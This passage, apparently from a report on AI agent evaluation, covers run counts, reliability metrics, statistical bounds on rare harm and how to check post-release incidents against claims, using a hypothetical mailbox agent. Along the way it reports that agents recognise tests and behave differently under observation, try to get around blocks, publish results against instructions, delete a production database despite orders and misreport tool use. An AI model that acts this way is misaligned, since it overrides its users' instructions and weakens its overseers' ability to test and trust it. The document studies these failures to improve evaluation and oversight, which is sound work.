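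In the Erdős tests, a program checks each proof at almost no cost and a failed attempt does no damage, so the formula reduces to c/p. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that a resolution costs about $10,000, based on 2 successes in 68 attempts at $300 each. That is an average over the whole set, so spending $10,000 on a particular conjecture might achieve nothing. Astra resolved the same two conjectures every time it tried them, but none of 56 others in 172 completed attempts.

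### Setting limits for the mailbox

The main limits should come from the intended deployment. For the mailbox agent, these are six hours, the token budget in the claim, the owner's usual response times and the machine the agent will run on. The benchmark should then test limits on both sides, such as three hours and twelve, to show how much the result depends on the choice. With invented results from 200 runs at each limit, the report might read:

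| Time limit | Succeeded | Finished but failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 88 (44%) | 12 | 100 |
| 6 hours | 150 (75%) | 24 | 26 |
| 12 hours | 160 (80%) | 34 | 6 |

With a three-hour limit, most failures are timeouts, so a faster model or more time would probably help. With a twelve-hour limit, most failed runs finish with a wrong result, and more time would do little. A pass rate alone wouldn't show this difference. Timeouts still count as failures, and the grader should inspect the mailbox after each one, because the agent may already have deleted something without approval.

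Some runs fail because the model's provider has an outage or refuses a request. Trashchenkov's benchmark retries only these runs, records the reason for every retry, and reports results with and without the retries. Suppose 60 of 100 mailbox runs succeed, 30 fail and 10 stop because of provider faults. If 6 of those 10 succeed when repeated, the score is 60% without retries and 66% with them. The harness must not retry the agent's own failures, because this would inflate the score. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would score 84% with a second chance after every failure.

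The score with retries is a better measure of the agent, but the score without them is closer to what the owner will experience. Even if her harness retries automatically, she may not get the higher score, because the benchmark restarts from a clean copy, whereas her mailbox would already be half sorted. Outages also complicate tests with deadlines. Froger and colleagues pause the simulation while they wait for a response, then move its clock forward by the time the response should have taken.

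Provider delays also vary over the day. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores changed with the time of day, though they haven't measured the effect. Spreading the runs over several days would keep a single slow period from determining the result.

### Claims that need a generous budget

Tight limits can understate what a determined user could achieve. Astra, for example, resolved more of the Erdős conjectures when the researchers spent more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Those 17 include work by other systems and possibly by people, so they don't show how Astra's results change with spending. But AI had passed Astra's 3% score within two months, so that score was not the limit of what AI could do.

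The objection matters most for claims that a model cannot do something, especially something dangerous. An attacker may spend far more than an ordinary customer and try many times, so the test needs a generous budget and several harnesses. Even a flattened curve is weak evidence that the model can do no better. Froger and colleagues suspect that their curves flattened partly because the standard harness lacked something the models needed.

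Success after two days doesn't support the claim that the mailbox agent will do its work in six hours. A claim about damage needs a test at least as long as the deployment, since an agent stopped after one hour has had less time to delete anything. If owners can raise the six-hour limit, the benchmark should measure unapproved deletions at the highest limit they can choose.

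## How many runs and tasks does a claim need?

The number of runs needed depends on whether the claim is that the agent can do the work, usually does it, or almost never does harm. One success shows that an agent can sort a mailbox, and a few hundred runs can show that it usually does. The deployment claim also requires that the agent delete something without approval in no more than 1 run in 1,000. Supporting that takes about 3,000 runs, even if none of them includes an unapproved deletion.

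### At least once, or every time

Two measures with similar names answer very different questions. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

pass@k suits work where somebody can cheaply pick out the good attempt and the bad ones do no harm, such as the Erdős conjectures, where a program checks each proof. It doesn't suit the mailbox, because a failed attempt may already have deleted a contract. If the owner runs the agent every week, she should look at pass^8, the chance of eight good weeks in a row.

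A benchmark calculates pass^k for each task and then takes the average. The overall success rate is not enough to work it out. These three invented agents all succeed in 90% of runs:

| Success rates on the tasks | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every task | 0.43 | almost 1 |
| 1.0 on half the tasks, 0.8 on the other half | 0.58 | almost 1 |
| 1.0 on nine tasks in ten, 0 on the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 |

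With the second agent, an owner whose mailbox resembles the easier tasks will have eight good weeks, but the chance of that is 17% if the mailbox resembles the harder tasks.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 65% of its runs. If its chance of success had been 65% on every task, it would have succeeded in all five runs on about 6 tasks, but it did so on 27. Benchmarks should therefore publish the number of runs and successes for each task.

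Raising an observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. The unbiased estimate from c successes in n runs is the share of all possible choices of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 9 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives 9/45, or 0.20, for pass^8, whereas 0.9^8 is 0.43. Khurdi uses estimators of this kind for both success and avoiding damage. These estimators need at least k runs of every task.

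### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent does harm with probability p in each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above the bound, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one harmful run.

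| Runs without harm | 95% upper bound | Harmful runs this still allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The 3/n rule is inaccurate for very small samples. In Khurdi's held-out group, five pairings of model and task did damage on at least one run, but none did damage on every run. The rule gives an upper bound of 60% for the share of such pairings that would always do damage, but the exact bound is 45%.

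One harmful run in n raises the upper bound on the true rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The hypothetical agent made unapproved deletions in 1 of 200 runs, so its true rate could be as high as 2.4%. It could also be well below the claim's limit of 0.1%.

An agent has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of completing 3,000 runs without harm. If its true rate of harm is 1 in 1,000 runs, it passes this test only 5% of the time. At 1 in 3,000, it passes 37% of the time, and at 1 in 30,000, 90%. If the agent fails and the developer changes it, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier clean runs came from a different agent. At $4 a run, each attempt costs up to $12,000.

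The claim's other rate is easier to test. At least 95 runs in 100 must leave no more than 40 messages in the wrong folder. A test of 200 runs supports this at the same 95% confidence only if at most 4 runs exceed the 40-message limit. An agent that stays within the limit in 97% of runs would pass this test only 28% of the time, so a developer with a good agent may want more runs.

A small number of runs is especially likely to miss occasional damage. On the approval task where a single run would have missed Claude Opus 4.6's damage 84% of the time, four runs would still have missed it about half the time. It would take 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

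### Why repeating a few tasks is not enough

These calculations assume that every run is an independent sample of the work the claim covers. Suppose a benchmark has 20 test mailboxes, and none contains messages from a client whose emails look like advertising. Running the agent 150 times on each mailbox gives 3,000 runs, but no evidence about how it would treat such a client.

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task has the same success rate, and 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. With T tasks, m runs of each and an average success rate p, the variance of the score is

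Variance = (p(1 − p) / T) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Running each task more times shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Khurdi estimated ρ at 0.212 for damage across 100 pairings of model and task, and cites an estimate of 0.48 for scores on ClawsBench, another test of workplace agents. These estimates measure different things, so the difference between them means little. But even at 0.212, running 20 tasks 50 times each is equivalent to only 88 independent runs, and more repetition could never raise that above 94, whereas running 1,000 different tasks once each would be equivalent to 1,000 independent runs.

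New tasks also cost more than new runs. If a task costs c_task to build and a run costs c_run, the most precise score for a given budget comes from about this many runs per task:

m = √((c_task / c_run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a new test mailbox costs $400, a run costs $4 and ρ is 0.5, then 10 runs per mailbox is the best choice for measuring the average. But detecting a harmful action that depends on an unusual mailbox requires more mailboxes.

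A simple way to compute an interval is to resample whole tasks. For a benchmark of 50 tasks, a program draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each task it draws. It calculates the score, repeats this several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Fu and colleagues resample tasks for the error bars on their 20 repair tasks. To compare two agents, the program should use the same draw for both and record the difference in their scores, so that an unusually hard draw affects both.

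The correction can widen the margin of error substantially. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 succeeded in 111 of 250 runs, or 44%. Treating the runs as independent gives a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. Using the variation between tasks gives 10 to 13 points, depending on how the successes were spread over the 31 tasks that GPT-5 solved at least once.

Tasks can cluster too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families. An agent that fails one task in a family is more likely to fail the others, and METR gives large families less weight for this reason. The resampling should draw families first, then tasks within them. Test mailboxes generated from the same template would form a family.

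Resampling fails when no run caused harm, because every resample is then also free of harm and the interval runs from zero to zero. A safe alternative is to apply the exact formula to the number of tasks. With 20 mailboxes and 150 harmless runs on each, the upper bound is 0.1% if all 3,000 runs are independent, but 14% if the agent either always or never does harm on a given mailbox. The 14% bound is very cautious, but it holds however strongly runs on the same mailbox are correlated.

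### How precise is a long time horizon?

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If an agent always passed three of those five and always failed the other two, the share of all such tasks it could do might be anywhere from 15% to 95%, and running it another hundred times on the same five would not narrow that range.

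The upper limit is particularly uncertain because METR needs tasks that an agent fails to tell how far its ability extends, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for the model, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval was too wide for Lee to tell whether progress had really accelerated.

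Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. That is well within the range of METR's task lengths, so it depends less on the five longest tasks. It is also more useful to a buyer, though an agent that fails one time in five is still far less reliable than the mailbox claim requires.

Some of the error comes from the times recorded for humans. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no valid measurement. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, and the intervals widened by only 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and running the agent more times would not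 reveal the error. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon.

Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November 2026 update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Before relying on a one-week horizon, a buyer should find out how many tasks of that length METR used and how many of them people had completed. The treatment of runs in which the agent cheated can matter even more, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

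### Agents that are consistently wrong

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released over about two years. Each agent attempted every task five times, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and a set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, so their pass^k scores were lower than their pass@k scores.

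Their reliability score combines an agent's consistency between runs, how well it predicts its own success, and how well it copes with changes in its instructions and tools. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Repeating the mailbox task with one fixed wording would miss this, so the benchmark should use several wordings of the same request across its runs.

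Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as

Consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It is also 1 if the agent always fails, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. A buyer who saw only this number could choose an agent that never does the job. The measure is also slightly generous with few runs. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 over five runs per task, not zero.

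Consistent failure is common. On 19 of the 50 tasks in Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 submitted a code change all five times and failed the tests all five times. Repeating these tasks and taking the most common answer would not help, since all the answers are wrong. When Mehta prompted GPT-5 to state its understanding of the bug before editing anything, its success rate rose only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

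Mehta concludes that the agent misreads the task in the same way each time, because the five failed changes for one task had an average text similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for changes for unrelated tasks. This evidence is weak, since two attempts at the same bug will usually edit the same part of the program. Some of the failures may also be due to flaws in the benchmark. Of the 50 tasks, 8 were not solved by any model, and OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

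The paper also says that for almost every task, either all five runs succeeded or none did. This overstates the consistency of GPT-5, whose totals imply mixed results on at least 11 of the 50 tasks. Repeated runs therefore reveal something about coding agents, but not an error that every run shares. If the mailbox agent mistakes a client for an advertiser in all 50 runs, its results will be perfectly consistent. The benchmark will catch the error only if it includes such a client and has the right answer recorded. Testing a second model may not expose it either, since on seven of Mehta's tasks, at least three of the four models made wrong submissions in all five runs.

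### Starting just before the risky decision

Most of a six-hour mailbox run consists of harmless sorting, so testing for rare deletions with complete runs is expensive. A cheaper method is to save runs at the point where the agent might do harm and continue each of them many times. The rate of harm that passes through that point is

P(harm) = P(reaching the point) × P(harm after reaching it)

Suppose an agent makes no unapproved deletions in 1,000 complete runs, but in 10 of them it has a list of advertisements to delete and the owner hasn't answered its request. The 95% upper bound on the probability of reaching this point is 1.7%. The evaluator then runs 1,000 short continuations from the saved points, and none does harm. If the continuations are independent, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm from these points is 0.3%. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound of about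 1 in 20,000 per complete run, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Reaching the same bound at that confidence with complete runs alone would take about 46,000 runs.

The saving depends heavily on the continuations being independent, but they come from only 10 saved points. If the agent always does harm from some points and never from others, seeing no harm from ten points means that up to 26% of such points could still lead to harm. The combined bound is then 0.44%, which is worse than the 0.3% from the original 1,000 runs alone. Finding more saved points is therefore much more useful than continuing each one 100 times.

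Evaluators can get more starting points by writing the earlier part of the run themselves, but this may change what the agent does next. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when their history already contained some, so an invented history that shows a careless agent could make the measured harm rate too high. An agent might also notice that it did not write the earlier steps, suspect a test and behave more carefully. Evaluators can check for these effects by comparing results from invented starting points with results from real ones.

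The method also misses harm that arises at any other point in a run. For example, the agent might delete a message while merging two folders, long before it asks the owner about advertisements. Evaluators still need some complete runs to find such points and to estimate how often the agent reaches the known ones.

A rate from these tests can look alarming if a reader mistakes it for the rate in ordinary use. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a block in 5% of runs, counting only runs that began just after one. The mailbox benchmark should publish the chance of reaching the risky point separately from the chance of harm after it. An owner who often leaves requests unanswered could then replace the first figure with her own.

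## Can incidents after release confirm or refute a score?

Suppose a developer releases the mailbox agent with the claim that it deletes something without approval in at most 1 run in 1,000. Every owner who uses the agent then adds a run to the evidence. These runs can refute the claim fairly quickly if it is badly wrong, but they can support it only if somebody knows how many runs there were and how many of the unapproved deletions were discovered.

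Even a well-built benchmark may give a different success rate from real use, because owners give agents different work from the benchmark's tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents predict faults in industrial machines. The pass rate was 84.1% on tasks about bearings but 42.7% on tasks about motors in the same format. When requests used the vague wording of a machine operator, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%.

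The mailbox owner may also give the agent permissions it did not have in the test, such as access to a shared company account. She may answer its questions an hour late, or change her mind. If the developer updates the harness every week, the agent she uses in March differs from the one tested in January.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does for real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can recognise a test. They showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a real user or a test. A separate monitor measured how often the model's private reasoning had addressed how someone would oversee or check the work.

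| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.1% |
| Tests for scheming | almost 100% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |

A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about whether it is being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 never wrote that someone was evaluating its alignment on SWE-bench, but it did so in 26.8% of cases in the tests for scheming, which look for covert misbehaviour.

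The model relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The mailbox benchmark has a similar cue in its client addresses, which end in ".test". This ending protects outsiders if a message escapes, but the agent can also infer from it that the clients do not exist. The benchmark's developer could buy an ordinary-looking domain and give the invented clients addresses there. To check whether the agent can still recognize the test, the developer could repeat the experiment with a mixture of test runs and real runs from owners who agree to share them.

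### Do better scores predict better results?

A benchmark has predictive validity if its results forecast results elsewhere. Patel and colleagues define this as the correlation between how agents rank on the benchmark and how they rank on tasks outside it. For n agents with no ties, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The value is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

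In a competition with 149 teams, the organisers ranked entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for the 20 entries compared on planning and −0.13 for the 13 compared on carrying out tasks. With only 13 entries, the 95% interval for the latter correlation is about −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from fairly strongly negative to moderately positive.

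A buyer who needs an error rate cannot rely on ranks alone. Even on planning, where the ranks mostly stayed the same, average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. If every mailbox agent did ten times as much damage in use as in testing, their ranks would stay the same and ρ would be 1.

Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents partly by how well their results hold up on new tasks, on other kinds of equipment and when the wording changes. They acknowledge that they have not tested this at scale. They also have no data connecting their rankings to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often operators override an agent.

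In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) got closer to real use. They asked people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to rate its work from one to five stars, and randomly varied the model behind it. They compared the change in ratings with the change in benchmark scores for seven types of work. For the move from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, the correlation was 0.66. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report a weak negative correlation, given as −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text.

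That negative correlation is doubtful. The differences printed in the table give a correlation of about +0.30, which becomes −0.35 if one type of work, fixing automated build checks, is left out. Seven types of work are too few to establish even whether the correlation is positive or negative. The individual disagreements are more informative. GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of work. On writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark but about 18% behind in the ratings.

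Ratings are also an imperfect measure of success, because only about 5% of sessions received one and a satisfied user may not yet have noticed a missing file. METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' merge decisions came closer to measuring whether the work was usable, but it covered only code.

Many organisations have no benchmark score that experience after release could confirm. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), all with agents in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the teams used no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, so experience with them is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a six-hour mailbox run.

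### Forecasting rates from real conversations

OpenAI has compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A model grader measures how often these replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, and these rates are the forecasts. After release, the same grader measures the rates in real conversations with the new model.

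The forecasts were usually close enough to be useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the observed rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

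A simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor, did about as well overall. The simulation's forecast was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average accuracy was no higher. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests based on difficult prompts.

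The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the two had matched exactly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The true rate of misbehaviour also changed over time, and for the median category it varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, which is another reason to record the exact version of the whole system.

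Agents are harder to simulate because their tool calls depend on files and services that keep changing. To simulate coding agents used inside OpenAI, the researchers had another model write the tool results. They gave this model the original trajectory, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. With this help, a judge model mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing, up from 11.6% without it.

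This method would not be enough to test the mailbox agent's most important claim. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a mailbox run contains 1,000 replies from the model, one unapproved deletion in 1,000 runs is one in a million replies, which is below that limit. The method also replays only a single turn, so it would not show how an error on message 40 affects the rest of a run.

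### A claim that use can refute

No incident can refute a bare score of 95%, because everyone expects some runs to fail. A refutable claim needs a rate, a level of severity, a count of exposure (the runs in which an incident could have happened) and a system version. The developer has to state all of them before release. Otherwise it is easy to argue afterwards that an incident was too minor to count, or that it came from the wrong version. For a stricter mailbox claim than the earlier one, the statement might be:

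> Version 3.2 of the agent, in the harness released with it, permanently deletes messages without approval in no more than 1 run in 10,000. The developer will count every run that starts. After the first 50,000 runs, it will publish the total and the number that included such a deletion.

If the true rate is r and there are n independent runs, the expected number of incidents is λ = n × r. For rare incidents, the chance of seeing exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

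P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

At the claimed limit, 50,000 runs would produce 5 incidents on average. The chance of 12 or more is about 0.005, so 12 observed incidents would be strong evidence against the claim. The best estimate of the rate would then be 2.4 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.2.

The developer can also announce in advance that 10 or more incidents will count as a refutation. An agent exactly at the limit would reach that number 3% of the time. The next table shows how often the rule would catch worse agents, and how much the answer depends on reporting:

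| True rate | Chance of 10 or more reports if all incidents are reported | Chance if half are reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | less than 0.1% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 54% | 3% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 93% | 22% |
| 5 in 10,000 | more than 99% | 80% |

The rule detects an agent with twice the claimed rate only about half the time when all incidents are reported, and almost never when half go unreported.

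Incidents may not be independent. If a harness fault always causes four bad runs at once, twelve incidents are only three separate events, and an agent at the claimed limit would have at least three such events 13% of the time. Twelve mailboxes were still damaged, but this is weaker evidence about the long-run rate than twelve independent incidents would be. A developer should therefore publish which incidents shared a cause.

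Even a serious incident does not establish a failure rate unless the number of comparable sessions is known. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database, although he had told it to make no changes. This one deletion refutes any claim that the agent would never do this. It would suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000 if it were the only one in 1,000 comparable sessions, but 1 in a million if it were the only one in a million.

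Incidents during testing should be counted separately from those after release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an evaluation, so adding that incident to those from customers' runs would mix testing with deployment.

### When nobody reports an incident

An owner may not notice a deleted contract until she needs it, and even then she may blame herself. If half of incidents lead to a report, an agent at the claimed limit would produce an average of 2.5 reports in 50,000 runs. The chance of no reports at all is e^(−2.5), or 0.08. If one incident in ten leads to a report, that chance rises to 0.61.

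When there are no reports, the rule of three needs an adjustment for the share q of incidents that people report:

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / (n × q)

If half of incidents are reported, 50,000 runs with no reports give an upper bound of 1.2 in 10,000, which is too high to support the claim of 1 in 10,000. Under-reporting does not weaken a refutation, because twelve genuine reports mean at least twelve incidents, and any unreported ones would only raise the rate. Mistaken reports can still inflate the count, for instance when an owner reports a deletion she forgot she had approved.

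Reports can also arrive late. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that an agent had accessed a Medicare portal in June, so a count published in July would have left it out. Pan and colleagues describe an agent for insurance approvals whose errors are discovered only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or a patient's wait for approval. A developer should therefore wait for some time after the last run in a count before publishing it, and correct the figure when later reports arrive.

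Developers can detect some kinds of harm without relying on reports. The mailbox service already logs deletions and approvals, so a program can compare the two logs for every run and count the mismatches without reading any messages. For harm that is harder to define, the developer can search trajectories. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when an action is as rare and obvious as deleting a database, a person can quickly dismiss false alarms, so the search should miss as little as possible.

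Such a search also helps estimate the share of incidents that users report. If it finds 20 unapproved deletions and owners had reported 8 of them, the reporting rate is about 40%. This assumes the search is no more likely to find deletions that owners noticed than ones they missed. If it is more likely to find the noticed ones, the true reporting rate is lower.

Neither California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, nor Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, requires incident reports to include an exposure count. SB 53 requires the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A regulator that received twelve such reports could not calculate an incident rate from them. SB 53 is also aimed at far more serious harm than a deleted contract,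 so an ordinary mailbox incident would not be reported to the regulator.

### Faults in the service around the model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run its models. Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases them to a small group of users. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

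One fault at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. As an illustration, if the wrong server lowered a request's chance of success by 20 percentage points, the average over all requests would fall by only 0.16 points, much less than the usual difference between two runs of the same benchmark. A later change in how the company distributed traffic raised the affected share to 16% in the worst hour.

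The fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a run with 200 requests would have an 80% chance of at least one misrouted request. In practice, later requests tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so the fault affected some users repeatedly. A count of exposure for a long-running agent should therefore use the same unit as the claim, which for the mailbox is the run.

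Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a plan to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. A benchmark run once before release cannot catch a fault introduced later.

The same problem can occur in a harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that developers use to reach the models directly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the changes went out in March and April 2026 and that each affected a different part of the traffic. In one case, according to Anthropic's account quoted in Willison (2026), the harness was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness clear it at every later turn,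 so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.

A benchmark that called the models through the API would not have tested any of these changes. A benchmark that used Claude Code would still have missed this bug if its sessions never sat idle for an hour. A mailbox owner would have triggered it by going to lunch before answering an approval request. The complaints therefore showed that the models' API scores could not support a claim about Claude Code, but they did not refute the scores themselves.

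### Failures during limited use, and a release that never happened

Internal use can reveal failures before customers encounter them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Existing evaluations had not captured some of its unwanted behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only in an internal chat.

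OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the following weeks. That is encouraging, but the post does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot put an upper bound on the true rate of serious circumvention.

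These failures show that the earlier evaluations did not cover everything important, but they cannot refute a predicted rate because the post does not give one. A developer that runs a limited trial could learn more by writing down its forecast first and publishing the number of runs afterwards.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. If the tests were right, shelving the model prevented harm, but without a public release there is no rate of incidents among customers to compare with the test results. When developers release only the models that pass, later incidents can show that a test was too lenient but not that it was too strict.

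Released models have all passed similar tests, so their scores may differ too little to show whether a higher score predicts fewer incidents. A restricted trial of a model that narrowly failed could provide some of the missing evidence, but it would be acceptable only if the possible harm is small and reversible.

### How to turn an incident into a test

Suppose version 3.2 of the mailbox agent deletes a signed contract because it mistakes the sender for an advertiser. The developer should first reconstruct the state just before the deletion, including the messages, the folders, the owner's approvals, any stored memory or compaction summary, and the exact model, harness and settings. A test based on Summer Yue's inbox, for example, would need enough messages to trigger compaction. The developer also has to replace private details without removing whatever misled the agent.

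The next step is to run version 3.2 on the reconstruction several times, since the agent may act differently each time, and confirm that it can fail. If it never does, the reconstruction may be missing something important. OpenAI notes that replays of its own incidents did not always lead to the same unwanted action, because of randomness and because it could not rebuild the environment perfectly.

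Suppose the old version deletes the contract in 20 of 100 replays. If the new version were no better, it would have an 11% chance of passing ten replays in a row. Its chance of passing 14 in a row would be below 5%. The developer should estimate the old version's failure rate from new replays and leave out the original incident, since that run would be in the sample only because it failed.

The developer then varies the case. The sender could be a lawyer or a school, the contract could be in an attachment, and the misleading message could come before or after a compaction. Some variants should contain an approved advertisement that the agent ought to delete. If the new version passes the original case but fails when the sender's name changes, the developer hasn't fixed the cause of the failure.

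Some variants should stay unpublished. Once an incident is public, its details can enter a model's training data, and developers may adjust the agent until it passes the published version. A private set can show whether the improvement extends to cases that are absent from the training data and new to the developers. This set will also become less useful if the developer checks every small change against it, so the developer should save some cases for the final version.

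OpenAI says that improvements on its incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use, although it gives no figures. When it replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. These results are evidence about known kinds of failure, but the next incident may come from something that none of the tests contains.

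The repaired agent is a new version, so the 50,000 runs of version 3.2 give some indication of how it will perform but cannot be counted as runs of the new version.
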